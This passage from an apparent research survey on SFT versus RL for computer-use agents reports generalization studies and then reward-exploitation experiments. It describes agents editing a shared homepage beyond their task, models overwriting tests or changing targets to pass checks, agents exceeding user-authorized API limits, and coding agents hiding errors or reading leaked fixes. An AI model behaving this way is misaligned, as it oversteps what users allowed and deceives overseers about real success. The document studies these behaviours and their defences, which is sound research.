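In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the SFT model's performance under new rules worsened as training continued. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) examined performance before this decline (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). They saved checkpoints throughout SFT on the card game and ran RL from more than a dozen of them.

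Success with unfamiliar card values peaked at around checkpoint 140 and then declined. Success with familiar values kept rising and the loss on familiar test examples kept falling, so the usual signs of overfitting were absent. RL recovered some of the lost ability when it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but it generally didn't raise success above the SFT peak.

Within that range, the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems, which gave RL both successes and failures to learn from. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL helps because many card problems have several correct answers. SFT penalizes a correct equation if it differs from the demonstration, while RL rewards any equation that works. Desktop tasks can often be done in more than one way too, such as with a menu or a keyboard shortcut.

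They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen models on mathematical reasoning by SFT and then on other mathematics problems by RL. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on six tests outside mathematics fell from 55.26 at its SFT peak to 51.11 at the end of SFT, and RL raised it to 54.64. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 46.36 to 41.98 and recovered only to 43.57.

"Restoration" describes the average better than it describes the results on two of the tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, RL raised the larger model's score to 71.43, above the 67.14 it had at the SFT peak. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score fell from 61.37 to 52.13 during SFT and then barely recovered, to 52.31.

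The SFT peak is also a demanding standard, because the researchers identified it from the unfamiliar test results, and the best of many noisy checkpoints tends to look better than it is. A developer can't choose a checkpoint using the applications that an agent will meet after release. Setting aside a few applications as a validation set would be a practical substitute, provided that they resemble the later ones.

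Longer SFT doesn't always damage performance on unfamiliar tasks. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one epoch, the models were better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and were worse at some tasks. Over eight epochs, several scores outside mathematics dipped, then rose above their starting levels. Qwen3-14B's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its coding score rose from 37.5% to 55.1%.

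This recovery depended on the data and the model. SFT on a lower-quality set of solutions reduced the coding score to 20.4%, and weaker models gained little or got worse even with good data. Model strength may explain much of the disagreement, because the models that Jin and colleagues trained on mathematics were smaller (3 and 7 billion parameters) and from an older generation. A checkpoint taken too late in one case, or too early in the other, makes SFT look worse than it could be, so comparing SFT and RL at a single switch point gives only weak evidence about either method.

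### An unfamiliar branch of a simulated app

The experiments in *GUI Exploration Lab* are closer to computer use. Besides RL on single actions, the researchers tried multi-turn RL, in which the agent navigated the simulated app by itself and earned a reward only for reaching the target page. After SFT, accuracy was 98.9% on routes like those in training and 55.5% in the unfamiliar branch. After multi-turn RL, it was 67.3% on the familiar routes and 63.3% in the unfamiliar branch.

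Multi-turn RL therefore narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar routes mostly by lowering the familiar score. The unfamiliar score was only 7.8 points higher than after SFT. Single-turn RL did almost as well on unfamiliar routes, at 63.1%, and kept its familiar score at 97.6%. Part of multi-turn RL's lower familiar score may come from the test, if it counts workable detours from the recorded route as errors.

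The researchers also altered the app. The table gives accuracy on tasks that require several clicks, in percent.

| Change to the app | SFT | Single-turn RL | Multi-turn RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfamiliar branch) | 41.8 | 52.3 | 52.4 |
| Icons in new positions | 12.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| Extra, irrelevant icons | 21.9 | 23.6 | 27.1 |
| New icon pictures | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| New icon names | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

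RL helped when icons moved or useless ones appeared, but made almost no difference when the icons' pictures or names changed. In the unaltered branch, an agent could combine single-click connections it had already learned during SFT. New names and pictures probably made that knowledge useless, and neither training method could replace it without letting the agent explore.

Exploration did help in a live version of the test. On routes requiring seven clicks, the SFT agent succeeded at least once in five attempts on 1.3% of tasks, and the multi-turn RL agent did so on 8.3%. All the agents still failed on the great majority of long routes.

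The advantage was smaller on real phone apps. After further training on 24,000 examples from real interfaces, the SFT, single-turn RL and multi-turn RL agents completed 12.9%, 14.7% and 15.5% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, or about 15, 17 and 18 tasks.

### From one environment to another

An agent trained by RL in one environment may get worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, from Meta, measured this in four text environments: the WebShop shopping site, Sokoban, the household simulator ALFWorld and the science laboratory SciWorld. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by RL in one environment at a time, using three training seeds, and tested it in the others. Of the 18 scores they report for environments outside the RL training, 16 fell after RL and two rose slightly.

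They ran these experiments from two starting models. The first had received only 20 steps of RL on WebShop. The second had received SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the team's own model-generated attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates before and after RL, with the relative change in brackets.

| RL environment | Test environment | In the SFT mixture? | First model | Second model, with SFT |
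|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 (−56.4%) | 38.3 → 34.0 (−11.2%) |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 (−20.5%) | 21.9 → 20.0 (−8.7%) |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 (−55.8%) | 38.3 → 30.5 (−20.4%) |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 (−58.1%) | 21.9 → 17.0 (−22.4%) |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 (+12.0%) | 14.1 → 9.8 (−30.5%) |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 (+2.4%) | 14.1 → 9.0 (−36.2%) |

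(For ALFWorld training and WebShop testing, a later table in the paper gives larger losses that conflict with its main results. The figures here use the main results.)

SFT reduced the loss wherever its data covered the test environment. The ALFWorld and WebShop examples weren't filtered for success, so the model may have benefited just from becoming familiar with those environments. In Sokoban, which the SFT data left out, the second model's performance fell and the first model's did not.

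This is suggestive evidence about coverage, but not a clean test of how much SFT to use, because the two starting models differ in their earlier RL, data and initial abilities. The first model learned WebShop in just 20 steps of RL, so that skill may have been unusually easy to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same model's ALFWorld success also fell by more than half after training on WebShop. Sokoban was the only environment outside the SFT mixture, so a peculiarity of Sokoban would look the same as an effect of missing coverage. The losses there are also only four or five percentage points, because success was already low.

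Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, obtained more favourable results for RL. They used RL, without further SFT, to train two Qwen2.5 models separately in each of five environments. Average success in the other four environments rose in eight of the ten runs, with changes across all ten ranging from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7. Success in the training environment rose by about 15 to 79 points.

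The two studies got different results on the same pair of environments. RL on ALFWorld raised WebShop success for both Qwen models, from 15.3% to 21.9% and from 28.6% to 34.3%, but lowered it for Meta's first model, from 34.4% to 15.2%. One possible reason is that the Qwen models were still learning general habits that help in any text environment, such as giving a valid command at each turn. Meta's models had already had some training as agents, so they may have had fewer of these habits left to learn and more specific skills to lose.

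The average also doesn't show how much results differ between environments. For the larger Qwen model, training on search questions raised WebShop success from 28.6% to 47.1%, while training in the grid world BabyAI lowered it to 10.3%. Results from a single unfamiliar environment are therefore weak evidence for a general claim about RL.

### Held-out desktop applications

In *ComputerSD*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested RL on real desktop software by training two 8-billion-parameter agents with GRPO on OSWorld-Verified. They left out tasks in the Chrome browser and tasks that involve several applications. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.2% in the training categories but fell from 23.0% to 21.6% in the two held-out categories. Its success rate on WindowsAgentArena rose from 19.2% to 23.3%.

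The fall in the held-out categories is small, about two of 139 tasks. The other agent, EvoCUA-8B, had the same 1.4-point decline, and its score on WindowsAgentArena fell only from 24.4% to 24.2%. The results show no benefit from RL in unfamiliar applications, but they do not establish that it harmed either agent there. The averages cover three test runs, not three training seeds.

The improvement in the training categories may also overstate how much the agents learned. The 222 tasks in those categories and the 139 held-out tasks make up the full benchmark of 361, so the agents were apparently tested on the same tasks they had practised.

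A new operating system may have been easier to handle than a new application. Like OSWorld, WindowsAgentArena includes office software and a code editor, so a Qwen agent that had learned those programs on Linux could apply some of that knowledge on Windows. However, it had no RL practice with Chrome.

Du and colleagues proposed a method that adds feedback after each action to GRPO's final reward. A separate model compares the screens before and after the action, then suggests what the agent should have done. The method raised success in the held-out categories to 27.5% for the Qwen agent and 35.4% for EvoCUA-8B. The separate model was trained on annotations by Kimi K3, a much stronger model, so the improvement may come partly from Kimi K3's knowledge. The result suggests that training agents on their own attempts doesn't have to transfer as weakly as it does under ordinary GRPO.

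### Forgetting earlier apps

Applications change after an agent's release, and developers may want to train it on new ones without starting over. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CGL*, studied this by training phone agents on seven categories of apps, one after another. If $A_{n,k}$ is accuracy on category $k$ after training on category $n$, their measure of forgetting for $N$ categories is

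$$\mathrm{FM}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(A_{N,k}-A_{k,k}\right).$$

An agent that scored 80% on shopping apps right after learning them and 74% at the end would contribute −6 to the sum.

With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the result was −5.73 points for sequential SFT and −0.62 for GRPO after an initial SFT stage on the first category. The ranking was the same in two other category orders. GRPO also finished with higher average accuracy per step (81.5% versus 76.9%).

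Much of this difference seems to come from how far each update moved the model. GRPO included a penalty for straying from a reference model, and its learning rate was a tenth of that used for SFT. Adding a similar penalty to SFT reduced forgetting to 1.01 points, closing about 92% of the gap. A developer who mainly wants to preserve old skills could therefore try a form of SFT that moves the model less before resorting to RL.

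The CGL method combines SFT and RL in each stage. It uses a demonstration when none of the agent's attempts earns full reward, and it removes any part of the SFT update that opposes the RL update. With this method, forgetting was almost zero and accuracy per step rose to 82.3%. The tests use recorded screens from apps that the agent had trained on, so they measure how well it retained old skills rather than how well it handled new apps.

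### How unfamiliar is unfamiliar?

Much of the disagreement arises because the tests change different things. The card game and street navigation tests kept the task the same but changed a rule, a command or the scenery. The Meta study changed almost everything, including the goal, the available commands and the form of the observations. A model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

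RL transfers most reliably when the agent already knows the environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the larger Qwen model in the study by Xi and colleagues improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on hard ones. *MEM1* (2025), which trained a model to answer several search questions within one task, found a similar advantage on longer tasks. The RL version was trained on two questions at a time, and the SFT version on one, two or three. When given six questions, the RL version answered an average of 1.63 correctly, compared with 0.09 for the SFT version. With 16 questions, the RL version averaged only 1.90 correct answers, so it remained poor at long tasks even though its performance did not collapse.

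Results on new task types within a familiar platform are harder to interpret. In the ServiceNow study, adding RL after SFT gave a clearer gain on new goals than on held-out tasks, many of which resembled the training tasks. Tests labeled "out-of-domain" also aren't always harder. In the protein study, scores were higher on unfamiliar species than on familiar ones.

A new application can require facts that the agent cannot infer, such as which menu contains a setting. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes a benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, that separately tests new versions of a task, new task types and new apps. In that work, training on interactions with the target app improved performance in that app. If developers can identify the application in advance, using some compute for practice in it may be more useful than adjusting the original split between imitation and reinforcement learning.

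The starting model also affects how much of the improvement transfers. *MobileForge* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter agents on tasks derived from AndroidWorld and tested them on another phone benchmark, MobileWorld. Less of the improvement transferred for the agent based on Qwen, a general-purpose model, than for the one based on GUI-Owl, which was already specialized for operating interfaces.

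### Breadth of demonstrations

The same number of demonstrations can cover more or fewer applications, commands and solution methods. The Sokoban and Meta experiments both suggest that this variety affects what an agent can do later, as does the phone experiment by Yao and colleagues. When they used SFT to train on all seven app categories together, accuracy per step reached 83.5%, higher than when they used GRPO or their combined method to train on the categories in sequence. A developer who already has demonstrations from every category may not need RL to prevent forgetting.

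*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the breadth of training data in mathematics. RL used eight attempts at each problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution. SFT matched RL at mathematics but did worse on other reasoning tasks. Increasing the SFT data to about 39,000 correct attempts nearly closed that gap. With 138,000 attempts, including incorrect ones, SFT performed about as well as RL.

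The larger datasets contained more of the rare solution methods, and the models used those methods more often on other reasoning tasks. The best SFT data took 90% of its examples from an RL-trained version of the same model and 10% from a larger model, and it led to better results outside mathematics than RL did. However, producing most of those examples required running RL first. Some of the measured gains may reflect better-formatted answers, since the original model scored only 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would give about 10.

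Broad SFT can also help with unfamiliar interfaces. The OS-Helix desktop agent did almost as well without demonstrations from the benchmark's own applications as with them. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) trained phone agents on synthetic demonstrations matched to their ability. On a test with device types and screen sizes absent from training, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B scored on average 1.46 times as high as the original model. Neither result compares SFT with RL, but both are evidence against the idea that SFT only memorizes.

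Variety can also help RL generalize. The Meta researchers added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during RL, such as a description of an unrelated object in the room. Average success in the other environments rose in all six combinations of starting model and training environment they tested. With the added details, the first model's success after ALFWorld training rose from 15.2% to 23.8% on WebShop but fell from 14.0% to 11.2% on Sokoban.

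Researchers could separate the effect of demonstration breadth from that of the compute split by training agents on 1,000 demonstrations from either two applications or twenty, then switching to RL at several different points in each case. If RL's advantage on unfamiliar applications shrank with the broader set, some of RL's apparent benefit would be due to narrow demonstrations.

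## Experiments on reward exploitation after imitation and reinforcement learning

The ServiceNow study contains a clear case of reward exploitation by a web agent. One WorkArena task is to order hardware through the company's catalogue. During long training runs, Vattikonda and colleagues saw an agent with administrator rights skip the catalogue and instead edit its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. The order met the success condition, so the agent earned its full reward.

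The edit stayed in place after the attempt ended, so other agents later started from the altered homepage and failed for reasons unrelated to their own training. Agents also created and deleted other page elements to save clicks. The researchers recommend a tighter sandbox, in which agents can explore but can't make permanent site-wide changes.

Both routes to the order earn the same final reward, but discounting favours the shorter one. Cutting a six-step order to four steps raises the credit that reaches the first click by about a quarter at a discount rate of 0.9, and makes it four times as large at 0.5. The lower rate worked best after heavy SFT, so heavily warm-started agents may have had the strongest incentive to save clicks. This is a guess, because the study doesn't report how often agents took these shortcuts or compare agents with different switch points.

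Measuring reward exploitation requires a second check that the agent cannot influence. The experiments with such a check used coding and tool-use tasks rather than browsers or desktops, so they are indirect evidence about web and computer-use agents.

### One bad demonstration in eighty

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a single-turn coding task with two rewards. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns two files, one containing the expression and one containing the test that checks it, and it can edit both. The proxy reward, used in training, is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, used only for measurement, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An attempt counts as exploitation when

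$$R_{\mathrm{proxy}}=1 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\mathrm{true}}=0 .$$

In one problem, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. One trained model changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another replaced the test with a function that always returns "True".

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions for the demonstrations, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were exploits that o4-mini had produced unprompted when it couldn't find a real solution. The filter couldn't remove them because it used the same reward they exploited. Web-agent developers who keep only the teacher attempts that pass a checker run the same risk.

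Khalifa and colleagues first ran GRPO on eight Llama and Qwen models without any SFT. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test, while the other six got better at the arithmetic. They then gave the resistant models five epochs of SFT on the contaminated demonstrations before RL. Exploitation was close to zero when RL began, but several models learned it within 100 steps. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B exploited the test in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose its most likely token, and in 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Qwen3-8B also reached a very high rate. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout.

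In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the true reward fell as exploitation spread. The models were exploiting the reward on problems they had been solving correctly, as well as on problems they couldn't solve.

Contaminated SFT might differ from no SFT because of the SFT itself rather than the bad demonstrations. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the demonstrations, then repeated the SFT and the identical RL on Qwen2.5-7B. Exploitation stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of all the remedies they tried. Both versions had the same RL and almost the same amount of SFT, so the difference can be explained by the content of about 190 demonstrations but not by the split between the stages. They report no repeat runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance alone.

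### Five, ten and twenty percent

Another test kept the SFT set at 2,000 examples but replaced honest solutions with exploits, so that exploits made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. The table gives approximate exploitation rates (%) late in RL.

| Model | RL alone | 5% exploits in SFT | 10% or 20% exploits in SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Did not learn to exploit | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Did not learn to exploit | 40 | 45–52 |
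| Qwen2.5-3B | 60 | 19 | 45–52 |

Exploitation began later in all three models when the share of exploits was 5%. Raising the share from 10% to 20% made little difference, possibly because of how the sets were built. The 20% set needs 400 exploits, about twice as many as the original data contained, so it must include repeats or newly collected examples. If the extras were repeats, the 20% set added hardly any new kinds of exploit.

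The number of exploits in the imitation data is a poor guide to how often a model will later exploit the reward. Llama 3.2 3B reached an exploitation rate of about 80% when 100 of its 2,000 training examples were exploits, but stayed below 20% when 190 of 15,599 were. The researchers conclude that the proportion of exploits matters. However, the larger set also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, so the model may have started RL better able to earn the reward without exploits.

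The bottom row of the table differs from the others. Qwen2.5-3B exploited the test in about 60% of attempts after RL alone, but in only 19% after SFT with 5% bad demonstrations. This compares a final evaluation with a training curve, and may involve only one run of each, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. The result still suggests that even flawed SFT can reduce exploitation in a model that would have learned to exploit the test through RL alone, presumably because the other 95% of the examples taught it to solve the problems.

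At the original 1.2%, smaller models seemed more resistant than larger ones, but either size or training method could be the reason. The researchers updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models and used LoRA for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones.

### The method and the habit

The demonstrations influenced how models cheated as well as how often. After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-7B almost always overwrote the test, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B, trained by RL alone, left the test untouched and always changed the target. These are different models, so SFT may not explain all of the difference.

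Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, showing them up to three test cases and hiding the rest. Another language model flagged solutions that merely copied the visible answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after SFT and RL, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after SFT and reached 17% only after RL. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, the three models ended between 10% and 14%.

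Overwriting a test and copying its answers are different tricks, so the models had apparently learned a general habit of trying to pass the check. No comparable experiment exists for web and computer-use agents, but this result is a reason to worry about a flawed checker in one training application, even if the agent will never use that application after release.

### Exploitation after too little imitation

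Cutting SFT isn't a safe response to dirty demonstrations. In experiments on SFT and forgetting, Jin and colleagues observed reward exploitation when RL began from the original model or from an early SFT checkpoint. Their evidence is a single example, in which an RL-only model's reward climbs while its success rate stays low. They don't report a rate for each checkpoint or describe what the model did to earn the reward, so the result shows that exploitation can happen but not how often.

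GRPO's credit assignment suggests why SFT on clean demonstrations might make RL less likely to reinforce exploits. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, with one exploit that earns 1 and seven honest failures that earn 0. The exploit gets an advantage of about +2.5, the only positive one in the group. If three of the seven honest attempts had succeeded, the exploit and each honest success would get about +0.9. An agent that rarely succeeds has little else to learn from when it finds an exploit, and SFT on clean demonstrations gives it honest successes that RL can also reinforce.

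Jin and colleagues also ran 400 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B without SFT, and its score on a safety test fell from 74.5 to 6.5. Its score on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, also fell, from 33.9 to 15.2, well below the 25 expected from guessing. The model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the tests could score, which could account for much of the drop in the safety score as well.

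Six of the eight models in the arithmetic experiments learned no exploit from RL alone, so skipping SFT doesn't always lead to exploitation. Whether a model learns an exploit depends on how easily it can find a loophole and how often it can earn the reward by doing the task as intended.

### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays more

An exploit in the arithmetic task earns no more than a correct answer. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied tool-using agents on tasks where a violation earns strictly more than anything the agent could do within the rules. Write $T$ for all the runs that the software allows, $C$ for those that also respect the user's stated limits, and $V(\tau)$ for the task reward of run $\tau$, measured from a fixed baseline. Each of these conflict tasks satisfies

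$$\max_{\tau\in C}V(\tau)\;<\;\max_{\tau\in T\setminus C}V(\tau),$$

and each also has at least one run in $C$ that completes the task. The agent can always do its job properly, but cheating pays better.

In the API tasks, for example, the agent completes jobs using local computation and requests to an external service. The agent has read instructions that state how many requests the user has authorised, but the service will accept more. Extra requests get more real work done, so the reward measures completed work as intended, but it does not account for the limit.

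Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, without an SFT stage, on a mixture of conflict tasks and ordinary tasks in which the extra resources were authorised. The table gives the share of attempts on unseen tasks in which the agent broke a limit and earned more than was possible within the rules. "Allocation" is a second type of task, in which the agent divides a limited resource over several periods.

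| Training mixture | Tasks used in training | Conflict tasks among them | API violations | Allocation violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% conflict | 64 | 16 | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| 100% conflict | 64 | 64 | 81.3% | 37.5% |
| 25% conflict, 128 updates | 256 | 64 | 97.9% | 83.3% |

The diluted mixture looks much safer after the same amount of training, but it loses that advantage with more training. By 128 updates, the agent had encountered as many conflict tasks as the agent in the middle row, and it broke the limit in 47 of 48 API attempts. The ordinary tasks had delayed the violations but not prevented them. Each row describes one trained agent, so the exact percentages could change if the experiment were repeated.

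Developers who measured only task success would have missed the problem. On API tasks that authorised the extra requests, the agent completed all the useful work after 128 updates, while the original model completed 83%.

In a third type of task, the agent repairs software and publishes evidence that the repair works, but it can also submit an outdated report. Training on task reward raised the reported score close to its maximum, but actual repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208 on a scale of 0 to 1, even in the version with looser rules. Under the stricter rules, the agent broke a rule and benefited from it in all 48 attempts.

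### How large a penalty has to be

Shen's remedy subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any run that breaks a limit at any point. If $V_c^*$ is the best value available within the rules and $V_s^*$ the best available by breaking them, then obeying becomes the best strategy only when

$$\lambda > V_s^*-V_c^* .$$

In one of the test tasks, the agent prepares a billing release. The best rule-abiding run scores 0.87, and a known violation scores 0.91. If that is the highest-scoring violation, the gap is 0.04. A penalty of 0.03 would lower the violation's score to 0.88, still above the rule-abiding run, while a penalty of 0.05 would lower it to 0.86, below the rule-abiding run.

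The training runs used a penalty of 1, far above this gap, and a checker that detected every violation. A checker that detects a share $d$ of violations imposes an average penalty of $d\lambda$. For the average penalty to exceed a gap of 0.25, the checker has to detect more than a quarter of violations if the penalty is 1, and more than half if it is 0.5. These thresholds assume that the agent doesn't learn which violations go undetected.

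The agent trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in 8.3% of restricted API attempts, compared with 27.1% for the original model and 75.0% for the agent trained on task reward alone. None of its violations was profitable. It scored 0.689 for useful work under the limit, slightly above the original model's 0.675 and well below the 0.908 that the unpenalised agent reached partly by cheating.

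Adding the penalty later was much less effective. Shen continued training an agent that had already learned to break the limits, once with the penalty and once without it. With the penalty, 34 of 48 restricted API attempts still contained a violation, compared with 44 without it. This experiment and the previous one differ in more than timing, but on this evidence a developer should apply the penalty from the first RL update instead of waiting for exploitation to appear.

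The caution learned this way carried over to some new situations. On 32 unseen tasks where the rules for valid evidence changed partway through, the original model finished without a violation in 67% of attempts. RL on task reward lowered this to 53%, and RL with the penalty raised it to 89%. All three agents completed the work itself in every attempt.

### Why the same penalty works better after good imitation

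Khalifa and colleagues also tested penalties, reducing the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. An honest solution earns 1 as well, so the reward gap before the penalty is zero and any penalty satisfies Shen's condition. All three penalties brought exploitation in the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B below 20%, and larger ones worked better.

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's mean, which can explain why the size of an exploit's reward still matters. Suppose a group of eight attempts has two honest solutions that earn 1, two exploits that earn partial reward, and four failures that earn 0. If each exploit earns 0.75, the mean is about 0.44, so training makes the exploits more likely. If each earns 0.25, they fall below the mean of about 0.31, and training makes them less likely.

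Now suppose that the model can't solve the problem, and the group has one exploit and seven failures. Any positive reward puts the exploit above the group's average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the reward, so an exploit that earns a reward of 0.25 gets the same advantage as one that earns 1. (This ignores the small reward for correct formatting, which makes no difference if every attempt gets it.) A partial penalty therefore has no effect on such problems until the model starts solving some of them.

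Clean SFT also raises the number of groups that contain an honest success, which are the groups in which a partial penalty can work. A developer of web agents who switches to RL very early may therefore need to cancel the entire reward for a detected exploit.

Warnings in the prompt worked less well than penalties. Telling the model not to modify the test suppressed exploitation faster than the penalties did, but the true reward fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one. With penalties, the true reward recovered and kept rising. The largest penalty also reduced exploitation on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

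### Predicting when exploitation takes over

Testing each SFT checkpoint for exploitation before RL may not reliably identify a safe switch point. The contaminated models would have passed such a test, since they all started RL with an exploitation rate near zero. If a checkpoint exploits its reward once in 1,000 attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one case.

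Even when a model's rate of exploitation before RL can be measured, it does not reliably predict how soon exploitation will become common during training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 RL runs on LeetCode problems with two built-in loopholes. The model could write its own test function or hard-code the answers to visible examples. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits. One model exploited its reward more often than another before training but reached onset later. For the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate also shifted onset substantially.

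Their simulator uses the whole training recipe to predict when exploitation will begin. For every training problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, an exploit, or neither. At each simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, calculates which ones GRPO would reward, and adjusts the probabilities for all problems, including those not sampled in that step. It learns the size of these adjustments from a few real runs. A hundred simulated runs then give a range of likely onset times.

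After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues predicted the onset for eight unseen recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The median prediction was off by 11.3%. Running each recipe five times and taking the median was off by 23.5% when compared with five further runs, which also shows that a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of onset.

Exploitation began earlier when the agent made more attempts per problem. If an exploit has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any one attempt, a group of 16 attempts will contain one 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 will contain one 6.2% of the time. Larger groups can make an early switch to RL workable because they help a weak agent find its first honest success, but they can also help it find a loophole. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier exploitation than many other orders, perhaps because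 the difficult problems then came together at the end, when honest successes were rare. The four problem orders that the researchers chose with the simulator delayed the onset of exploitation by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones.

Deng and colleagues did not vary the amount of SFT. Their simulator could in principle compare different points for switching from SFT to RL, because it takes the starting model's behaviour as an input. It is an open question whether adjustments learned from one SFT checkpoint would hold for another, given how much SFT changes a model's response to RL.

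### Demonstrations of a corrected mistake

If demonstrations can teach exploitation, they might also discourage it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes an attempt to discourage it in two large models. Early versions tended to look for leaked answers when repairing software. For example, when asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, a model installed a newer release and read the fix from its source code.

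The developers turned such cases into training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that turn, and continues with actions that follow the task. The original error stays recognisable, so each example shows both the temptation and the correction. They added these examples during mid-training, between pretraining and a short SFT stage, and found that the examples improved the model's behaviour.

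The models then went through RL with many other defences in place. The team removed leaked solutions from the training environments and cut off network access to published fixes. An agent repeatedly attacked the environments to find loopholes until it could find no more. During training, a grading model set the reward of any confirmed exploit to zero. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout RL for both models.

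*MiMo-V2.6* combines many defences and doesn't include a run without the corrected examples, so its result can't show how much those examples contributed. The 2% figure also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so even 2% would be 500 confirmed exploits per step, all of which would have been rewarded without the grader.

Milder forms of exploitation, which don't involve a stolen answer, may not appear in that count. In a side experiment without the grading model, the coding agents increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and added speculative code that might help a test pass. These behaviors favor passing the test over helping the user.

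Splitting a training budget by counting only the student's attempts and updates leaves out the cost of such supervision. Grading took 12.7% of the $2.6 million spent on RL for the larger model, or about $330,000, although the graders also judged the quality of honest solutions. Coding made up 68% of the RL tasks, and the reported exploits are all from software repair, so the right level of spending for web agents could be quite different.

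### Judges that see only the screen

When a model judges success, as in OpenWebRL and the work by Sumyk and Kosovan, the judge's mistakes matter more if the agent is weak. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes and mistakenly accepts 5% of failures.

| Agent's real success rate | Share of rewarded attempts that actually failed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 51% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% |

RL from the weakest agent would reinforce failures about as often as successes. A warm start that raises success to 25% removes most of the problem without any change to the judge. At first, most of the failures that the judge marks as successes would be honest mistakes, such as a form that looks submitted but isn't. They become exploitation as RL makes the behavior that the judge wrongly accepts more common, and the judge's error rate then no longer stays at 5%.

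The same judge's errors can also put failed attempts into the SFT data. If a teacher succeeds in 60% of its attempts and the developer keeps everything the judge accepts, 3.6% of the demonstrations will be failures, three times the share of exploits in the arithmetic data. A failed form submission is probably less harmful to imitate than a rewritten test, but no experiment has compared them.

The edited homepage showed that checking only the final result isn't enough either. For its office-work tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* describes checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases. A similar check in WorkArena could have caught the agent that altered its homepage, and would have let researchers count such edits for every switch point.

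## Safety tests of agents after each training stage

Checks for unintended changes are less useful when an agent causes harm by doing what the user asked, such as forwarding a document that happens to contain a password. Safety tests are meant to measure this kind of harm, along with harm that a user or an attacker asks for.

*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 desktop tasks built on OSWorld to test three cases: a user deliberately asks for something harmful, an attacker plants an instruction in material the agent will read (a prompt injection), or the agent misbehaves on its own. Other tests count the rules an agent breaks, whether or not any damage results. For example, a banking agent might send money to someone the account holder never named.

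### Harm in tasks that look harmless

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OS-BLIND, a benchmark that gives agents only harmless instructions. Its 300 handwritten tasks run on OSWorld's desktop. In 159 tasks, the environment contains a threat, such as a fake login page, a scam email or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes harm by carrying out the task, for instance by sending confidential credentials to an outsider.

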